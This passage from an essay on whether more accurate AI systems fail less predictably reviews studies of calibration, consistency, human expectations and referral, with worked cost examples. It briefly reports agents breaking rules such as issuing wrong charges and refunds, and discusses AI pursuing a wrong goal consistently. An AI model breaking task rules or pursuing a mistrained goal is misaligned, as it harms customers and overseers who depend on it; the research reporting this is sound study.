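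In a second study, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, and they often accepted wrong ones. They didn't become suspicious enough on harder questions, where errors were more common. The researchers found only two kinds of question where models made few errors and people caught most of them: easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify.

One contrary result was that the larger and further-trained models were less sensitive to how a question was phrased, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

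These findings come closer to showing a trade-off than anything in the Animal-AI data, but greater accuracy may not be the cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers trained models on more difficult examples and penalised hedged answers because they wanted high benchmark scores and helpful-looking replies. They propose penalising errors on easy questions more heavily and teaching models when not to answer. If that worked, a model could keep its accuracy and recover some of the lost warnings.

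The study also measured predictability only against human expectations of difficulty. A model that has stopped failing where people expect it to may still fail in a pattern that a trained assessor can learn. The models tested are old, and none used external tools or long reasoning before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but selected examples can't show how often such failures occur or whether they became less common.

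### Fifteen agents over two years

The broadest recent evidence comes from the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customers asking an airline for refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the rest.

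Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made software tools fail at random. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The components moved differently:

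| Property | Change in newer or larger models |
|---|---|
| Calibration | clearly better in recent models, especially Claude |
| Discrimination | better on τ-bench; flat or worse on GAIA |
| Outcome consistency | low throughout; smaller models often as consistent or more so |
| Stability under rewording | modestly better in the latest models |
| Rule-breaking | clearly less in recent models |

Calibration and discrimination are the measures most directly relevant to predicting failures. On GAIA, recent agents improved in calibration, meaning they better estimated how often they succeed, but they got no better at discrimination, or telling which tasks they had failed. The average user can therefore set expectations more accurately, but referral of doubtful tasks works no better than before. The τ-bench results show that both measures can improve together, at least on more structured tasks.

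The agents made all of these forecasts themselves, and an outside assessor might have found GAIA failures easier or harder to predict over time. The samples are also small. An agent that succeeded in 90% of its runs on the 26 airline tasks would fail only 13 of 130 runs, probably on the same few tasks, so its AUROC would be at least as uncertain as in the earlier calculation.

Mistakes in a benchmark can look like unpredictable failures by the agent. The researchers found that almost every agent had better predictability on the 26 checked airline tasks than on the full set, mainly because calibration improved. An agent that solves a task and confidently says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. As accuracy rises, errors in the answer key make up a growing share of recorded failures, and no predictor that judges the task correctly can foresee them.

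The low consistency of larger models is more surprising. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in word choice wherever a model's settings allowed it, but agents that could solve a task still often failed on some runs. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

The way consistency is calculated may also explain why a larger model can score lower than a smaller one. Consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task, so it can't be lower than (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the agent's overall accuracy. That minimum is 0.64 at either 90% or 10% accuracy, but zero at 50%. A small model that nearly always fails must therefore have a high consistency score. A larger model that succeeds on half of the same tasks can score lower because it sometimes succeeds on tasks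 that the small model almost always fails. Separating the two explanations would require comparing larger and smaller models on tasks where their success rates are similar.

The most capable models broke rules less often, which counts against the idea that capable agents are more erratic in every way. A language model judged whether agents followed rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations were rare, but the experiment had too few tasks to show how rare.

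### Random and systematic errors

A model can fail by giving the same wrong answer every time or by giving different answers on different attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how the balance between the two changes as models grow and tasks get harder. They split a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. A model's "error-incoherence" is its variance divided by its total error, so 0 means all its errors are consistent and 1 means they are all random.

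The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included graduate-level science questions, a general-knowledge exam, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question.

On every task, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but more incoherent.

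Model size had mixed effects on how random the errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate throughout. Their errors were less random on easy questions but as random or more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less systematic error and less random error, but systematic error fell faster, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

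Incoherence is closely related to the floor on forecasting error. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose a system succeeds on a task with probability *p*. Its average squared distance from the target of 1 is

1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the systematic part and the second is the random part. The random part is also the lowest Brier score that any forecast made before the run can reach. If *I* is the system's incoherence on this scoring, then

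floor = *I* × failure rate.

For a system with accuracy *q*, the constant forecast scores *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing the floor by this score gives *I*/*q*, so even the best forecaster can eliminate only a fraction 1 − *I*/*q* of the constant forecast's score.

Suppose a small model is 60% accurate with an incoherence of 0.3, and a large one is 90% accurate with an incoherence of 0.6. The small model's floor is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the large model's is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the large model is more predictable by that measure. But the best forecaster can eliminate half of the constant forecast's score for the small model and only a third for the large one. The large model fails less often, but forecasters can foresee a smaller share of the variation in its results. Both descriptions are correct, which is one reason people can look at the same models and disagree about whether predictability is improving.

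High measured incoherence doesn't always mean unpredictable failure. On multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues counted variation between different wrong answers as incoherence, so a model that never gets a question right but keeps changing its wrong answer is highly incoherent, even though its failure is predictable. Random failures may also be concentrated on recognisable tasks. Questions that led to long reasoning had lower accuracy as well as higher incoherence, so a user could refer such tasks elsewhere without knowing how any single attempt would go.

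The paper's broadest claim is that very capable AI will tend to fail through accidents rather than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Larger samples and a wider range of models would be needed to support this. Its comparison of different-sized models within one family stops at 32 billion parameters. The paper also cites a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, humans, AI models and organisations to be less coherent, but this only measures opinions. The researchers warn that their tasks had clear and correct targets, and they expect systematic error to dominate as a model becomes more capable if developers train it towards the wrong goal.

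Averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of answers and left the systematic part unchanged, but an agent whose actions can't be undone can seldom use averaging. Longer reasoning doesn't always make failures more random. Failures were more random when models reasoned for longer on their own, but larger reasoning budgets made most of the models slightly less incoherent.

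### Small changes in instructions

Accuracy and stability went together more clearly in a study of simple instructions, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). Dong, Zhang and colleagues took 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. For each prompt, they made a set of ten similar ones by rewording it, adding a harmless extra request or changing a detail such as the required word count. A model got credit for a set only if it passed all ten.

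Of the 46 models tested, GPT-5 was the most stable. It scored 95.9% on the original prompts, and its score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, when it had to pass every prompt in a set. The score fell by 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

Higher accuracy automatically raises this measure to some extent. If a model's results on each prompt were independent, it would pass all ten prompts in a set about 66% of the time at 95.9% accuracy, and 11% of the time at 80%. GPT-5 passed all ten about 78% of the time, which is more than independence would give, so its failures are concentrated in certain sets. This helps with forecasting, because success on one version of a request is then evidence of success on the others.

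The link between accuracy and stability isn't strict. Gemma-3-IT-27B, an open model from Google, ranked 17th for accuracy and 7th for stability. In a preliminary test of another model, changing a word limit from 600 to 610 could make many requests fail, which few users would expect. A stable model can also fail every version of a request that looks easy. The study therefore shows that one obstacle to predicting failures is getting smaller, but it doesn't test how predictable failures are.

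### A trade-off, a lag or no general relation

The evidence doesn't show that gains in accuracy usually make failures harder to foresee, as a general trade-off would imply. Recent models are better calibrated, break fewer rules and are less affected by rewording. On τ-bench, they also became better at recognising their own failures. In the PredictaBoard results, the best pairs of model and assessor on familiar questions all included highly accurate models.

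A lag would mean that predictability improves along with accuracy but more slowly. The overall reliability scores fit that pattern well, though rising accuracy may account for part of their improvement. But discrimination on GAIA stayed flat or got worse over two years of rapid progress.

The evidence best supports the view that accuracy and predictability have no general relation. Predictability depends on how developers improved accuracy, which tasks people assign and who forecasts the failures. Some cases do show a trade-off. Training that discouraged models from avoiding questions produced more right answers but also more plausible wrong ones. In the demand-rating study, OpenAI's o1 was more accurate than GPT-4o, but its failures were harder to forecast, especially on new benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-20B, however, a better predictor recovered most of the predictability that seemed to be lost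 with extra reasoning.

Proponents therefore can't assume that the most accurate system available is the least predictable, or critics that systems will become predictable without deliberate effort. Even where the more accurate system is less predictable, the difference matters to a buyer only if it changes which system is better after referral. The studies above mostly report accuracy and predictability separately, so they don't show whether it does.

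To settle whether more accurate systems fail less predictably, researchers would need to compare models that differ in one respect at a time, such as size, further training or reasoning effort. Each model would attempt the same tasks several times. Researchers would then train the same set of candidate predictors for each model, using the same amount of data from that model's own results, and test the predictors on both familiar and new kinds of task. To distinguish an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.85 with separate samples, they would need roughly 260 failures from each model, which means over 5,000 tasks for a model that is 95% accurate.

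They could then plot each pair of models' accuracy-rejection curves together. If the more accurate model's curve stayed above the other's at every referral rate, nobody would have a reason to choose the less accurate model for its predictability. If the curves crossed, the less accurate model would be better for users who refer more tasks than the crossing point. In the running example of 1,000 tasks, the curves cross when users refer about 12% of them. If such crossings were common among real models and usually came at a referral rate that users could manage, buyers would face a choice between accuracy and predictability in practice. If crossings were rare, or appeared only when users referred most of their tasks, buyers could usually take the more accurate model.

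## Whether people act on a forecast of failure

An accuracy-rejection curve shows what users gain if they refer the tasks most likely to fail. To get that gain, users have to form the right expectation about a task and then act on it. In the running example, with referrals at 0.1*C*, the predictable system costs less than the accurate one only if people refer at least 61% of the flagged tasks. A user who believes 80% of the flags and acts on 80% of those she believes refers 64% of the flagged tasks. The total is then about 95*C* per 1,000 tasks, compared with 100*C* for the accurate system. If both figures drop to 75%, she refers 56% and the total is about 108*C*.

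Trusting the system too much costs far more than trusting it too little. Letting the system attempt a flagged task costs 0.92*C* on average, compared with 0.1*C* for referring it, so the user loses 0.82*C*. Referring an unflagged task costs 0.1*C*, compared with an average of 0.02*C* for letting the system attempt it, so the user loses only 0.08*C*.

### What people expect after seeing a few answers

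Most people find out where a chatbot is reliable by trying a few questions and generalising from the answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model can do strictly more, but a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems. It will then fail on more of the questions it is given than the first model does.

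To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.81. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

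Nobody in the study had to decide whether to use a model. Vafa and colleagues assumed that a person gives a model a question when she thinks its chance of answering correctly is above a threshold, which is higher when a mistake would do more harm. They then scored eight models on how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' results, giving failures more weight at higher thresholds. GPT-4 scored best at a threshold of 50% but worst at 99%, where it scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

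This reversal is the basis for the claim that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are costly, but it's easy to read too much into it. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will succeed and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each question scores

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

and the researchers divide the average by the highest value the model could have reached. At a threshold of 99%, *α* is 99, so the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. People gave those questions a chance of success of a little over 60% for both models. The gap is about one percentage point, and since each score comes from 500 sampled pairs, some of it could be chance.

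Because of the division, failing less often also barely improves a model's score at this threshold. Suppose a strong model fails on 100 of 1,000 questions and a weak one on 500, and people hand over 62% of the questions the strong model fails and 61% of those the weak one fails. People then receive 62 wrong answers from the strong model and 305 from the weak one. So the result suggests that people may be slightly worse at anticipating a strong model's failures, but not that they would receive more wrong answers from it.

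The models are old, and there seems to be no direct replication with current ones. People's expectations may also have changed as they came to understand the models better, a possibility Vafa and colleagues raised.

Other experiments also suggest that people judge an AI as they would judge a person. Someone who is good at one kind of mathematics is usually good at others, and participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's abilities to be correlated in the same way, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people assume tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI, which can lead them to adopt it for the wrong tasks. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found the same habit when people predicted an AI's choices rather than whether its answers would be correct. Across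 a series of decision problems, their predictions of what GPT-4o would choose were on average closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Whether human difficulty still predicts failure

Judging an AI by human standards is a mistake only if the AI fails on different tasks from people. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether it does.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. He found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed with each other on an exam question and how well models agreed with human markers on it. Some of the questions that people marked most consistently were the hardest for the models to mark.

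However, the data covered only ten exam questions. The main estimate of the link was zero, but its 95% range ran from −0.27 to 0.28, so a moderate link in either direction is still possible. Disagreement between markers is also only one kind of difficulty, and it can come from a vague marking scheme. The subject of the question was a usable clue, since models agreed less with human markers on reading than on science. A teacher could therefore expect more trouble with reading without knowing how hard each question was to mark.

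van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, found a clearer link. They wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word, and had three people attempt each of the 200 test puzzles. The table shows how often four of the models solved each group of puzzles.

| People who solved the puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
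| None (43 puzzles) | 72.5% | 31.4% | 21.3% | 3.5% |
| One (47) | 90.4% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 6.4% |
| Two (53) | 93.4% | 68.6% | 41.5% | 1.9% |
| All three (57) | 95.3% | 78.9% | 55.8% | 8.2% |

The pattern is irregular for Mistral 7B, which solved very few puzzles of any kind, but the three stronger models did better where people did better. Using the number of people who solved a puzzle as the forecast gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model failed far less often, but human difficulty predicted its remaining failures just as well. The best baseline assessor in PredictaBoard also scored about 0.7.

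But this forecast required three people to attempt every puzzle, which defeats the purpose of using a model. A user who only guessed how hard a puzzle was would probably do worse. Word puzzles are also a narrow test, and familiar answers helped both people and models, which may not be true of other work. Together, the two studies suggest that how hard people find a task can still be a useful clue to whether a model will fail at it, but only for some tasks, and someone has to check this for each kind of task before relying on it.

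### Error patterns that people can learn

People may do better if they can watch one system for long enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which players inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Players could accept its answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The game assigned defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot them and could only learn to recognize when Marvin was wrong.

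In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object with a certain pair of features, such as small circles, and about no others. Players gradually learned the rule. One player first avoided small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and worked out after about 45 objects that colour didn't matter. Players earned less when the rule combined two such pairs, and usually when the objects had more visible features.

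The effect of randomness depended on where it occurred. When Marvin was sometimes right on objects that fitted the rule but never wrong on other objects, the share of players making the best choice still rose towards 100%. When Marvin was also wrong on 15% of the other objects, that share stayed near 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of this last result. With a 15% chance of error, accepting Marvin's answer earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, and pressing the button earns nothing. Players who pressed it made the wrong choice, but it lost them only 1 cent on average. The predictable system in the running example, which fails on 2% of unflagged tasks and 92% of flagged ones, falls between the versions that players mastered and the one they didn't.

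Players found out after every object whether Marvin had been right, which is more feedback than much real work provides. A bank that rejects a loan application, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The researchers also dropped the worst-performing quarter of participants, to remove people who weren't trying. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can learn a simple error pattern and will act on it when they bear the consequences immediately. Comparisons like this remain uncommon. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) describes little prior research on how different patterns of error affect teams of people and AI.

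### Updates that move the errors

People's knowledge of a system's errors can become useless when a developer replaces the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that an AI is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then improves its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts it.

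The researchers tested this with the same assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced no new kinds of error, players earned more than they would have without it. When it introduced new kinds, they earned less than players who kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

Given the payoffs, a few new errors are enough to produce this result. A player who knows the old pattern perfectly earns 4 cents on 80% of objects, or 3.2 cents per object on average. With the new version, perfect knowledge would earn her 3.4 cents. But if she keeps using the old rule, each percentage point of new errors among the objects she trusts costs her 0.2 cents per object, because a gain of 4 cents becomes a loss of 16. That is as much as the whole five-point improvement could have earned her.

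Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. When the researchers retrained a simple classifier of hospital deaths on 5,000 records instead of 200, it performed better overall but misclassified 60% of the cases the old version had got right. That was the worst of six comparisons, and few developers would increase the training data that much for a product already in use. But even in the best of the six, the new version misclassified 24% of the cases the old version had got right.

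A developer can reduce the problem by penalizing the new version during training for each error that the old version didn't make. Bansal and colleagues found that a small penalty kept more of the old version's successes with little loss of accuracy, but keeping nearly all of them could reduce accuracy much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, and the gains varied widely between them.

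This gives proponents a different reason to sacrifice some accuracy, which is to keep failures where people expect them. It also shows how quickly the benefit of a learnable pattern can disappear. The most popular models on OpenRouter change within months, so many users have little time to learn where their model fails.

### Acting on a warning

Even a person who expects a failure may not act. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes often had several seconds in which an attentive person would have seen the hazard. A numerical forecast also requires the user to weigh a stated chance of success against the downsides of a failure and of a referral. *Beyond Accuracy* cites earlier research showing that people have trouble interpreting probabilities, and even plain accuracy figures.

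Doctors override many of the drug-safety alerts they get in hospitals, but the override rate doesn't show whether they are wrong to do so. Suppose a doctor overrides 90 of 100 alerts, and only 8 of the 100 are correct. If the 10 she accepts include 7 of the correct ones, she is using the alerts very well. If she accepts 10 at random, her override rate is still 90%, but she will catch fewer than one correct alert on average. And if acting on an alert means a loss of 0.1*C*, overriding all 100 loses 8*C* and accepting them all loses 10*C*, so ignoring every alert would be better than obeying every one.

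The flags in the running example are right 92% of the time, so ignoring them would be much harder to justify. But a doctor who has spent years dismissing poor alerts may dismiss good ones too. A fair test of whether people act on forecasts would separately measure how often they override correct warnings and false ones.

Such a test should also let people choose between the AI and its fallback. Raux (2024) registered a plan for such an experiment in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*. Participants see about 60 mathematics questions, assign each one to a human or an AI, and learn at once whether their choice succeeded, with a small bonus for each success. Raux's theory predicts that people will use AI for tasks on which it may do worse than humans. If participants kept doing this after dozens of visible failures, a learnable pattern of failures would help people less than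 the assembly-line game suggests.

### Rarer failures and less checking

A system's accuracy may itself change what people do. *The valley of medium reliability* argues that people stay prepared when a system fails occasionally and are safe when it never fails, but become complacent when its reliability is in between. One of its examples is satellite navigation, which was at first too poor for anyone to trust blindly and became dangerous when it got good enough for people to follow without thinking.

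A more accurate system lets more failures through only if the share of failures that people miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If a system fails on 10% of tasks and people miss 10% of the failures, 10 failures per 1,000 tasks get through. If a better system fails on 2% of tasks but people miss 60% of the failures, 12 get through, because the missed share grows sixfold while the failure rate shrinks by a factor of five. At a failure rate of 0.1%, only one gets through even if people miss every failure.

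A lower failure rate can let more failures through even when people act sensibly. Suppose a failure that gets through costs the user *C*, and a check costs 0.05*C* and catches every failure before it does harm. With a failure rate of 6%, a sensible user checks everything, which costs 50*C* per 1,000 tasks. With a rate of 4%, she stops checking and accepts an expected loss of 40*C*. She is better off, but 40 failures now get through instead of none. If those failures harm other people, the lower failure rate has made those people worse off.

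Rarer failures also give people less to learn from. If Marvin was wrong on a fifth of the objects, the player who took about 45 objects to learn the pattern saw about nine errors. At a failure rate of 1%, a person would need about 900 tasks to see that many. The shortage of errors would matter even more if people learn mainly from errors, as Vafa and colleagues' results suggest.

The evidence supports parts of this argument but doesn't establish that the valley exists. The essay offers examples but no data. The Autopilot crashes fit the argument, but NHTSA didn't compare how closely drivers watched the road when using systems that failed more or less often. Researchers could test the argument by giving people systems with the same error pattern but different failure rates and counting how many failures they miss.

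If the argument is right, users of the accurate system need to stay alert all the time, while users of the predictable system may stop checking the unflagged tasks. A good forecast can then cause the complacency that the essay attributes to accuracy.

### Automatic referral

If users overlook the forecasts, software can decide for them by withholding every task whose forecast falls below a threshold, as driverless taxi companies do when they decline trips outside their service area. The predictable system then costs 36*C* whether or not anyone notices the flags.

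Somebody still has to set the threshold, which should depend on how much worse a failure is than a referral. They also need to know how well the fallback does on the referred tasks. Among the Dutch puzzles, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol fails most often on the 43 that none of the three people solved, so a simple rule would refer those first. But the model solves 72.5% of them and another person would probably solve few, so referring them would probably lower accuracy. Referral to a person would raise accuracy only on the puzzles that people find easy, where the model is least likely to fail. A referral rule for such tasks therefore has to forecast whether the fallback will succeed as well as whether the system will fail.

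Automatic referral also ignores what only the user knows. As *Beyond Accuracy* points out, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take her medicine when the records don't show it. A reasonable compromise is to let users refer extra tasks freely but require a reason before they can cancel a referral. In the running example, an unnecessary referral loses 0.08*C* and a wrongly cancelled one loses 0.82*C*, so letting users cancel freely would be justified only if their cancellations were right more than ten times as often as they were wrong.

 

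### What this does to each side's case

When users ignore some forecasts of failure, the case for the predictable system weakens more than the case for keeping the accurate one and improving its forecasts. The improved predictor described earlier flags 100 of the accurate system's tasks, and the system fails 84 of them. The table shows the cost per 1,000 tasks when people refer only a random subset of the flagged tasks and each referral costs 0.1*C*.

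| Share of flagged tasks referred | Predictable system | Accurate system with improved predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36*C* | 26*C* |
| 80% | 69*C* | 41*C* |
| 50% | 118*C* | 63*C* |
| None | 200*C* | 100*C* |

If users ignore every flag, the accurate system does no worse than it did without a predictor, but the predictable system attempts the 200 tasks it was supposed to hand over and fails on 184 of them. The accurate system still costs less if every flagged task is referred automatically.

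Proponents can answer that people will follow a simple rule more often than a trained predictor's flags. A driver can remember "It fails at night", check it against experience and apply it without any software, and the assembly-line game suggests that people do learn and follow such rules. A trained predictor may produce flags that nobody can explain. If people refer half of the accurate system's flagged tasks, the predictable system costs less once they refer more than about 84% of its flagged tasks. No study has compared how often people follow the two kinds of forecast, so it isn't known whether a gap that large is realistic.

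The critics' strategy has a similar weakness when no good predictor exists, because the accurate system then depends on people checking everything, and they may stop as failures become rarer. If software can enforce referral, the simplicity of an error pattern matters much less, and buyers can choose between systems by the quality of their forecasts and fallbacks. But a simple pattern may justify giving up some accuracy when a person has to notice the danger and act in time, as long as the next update doesn't change the pattern.
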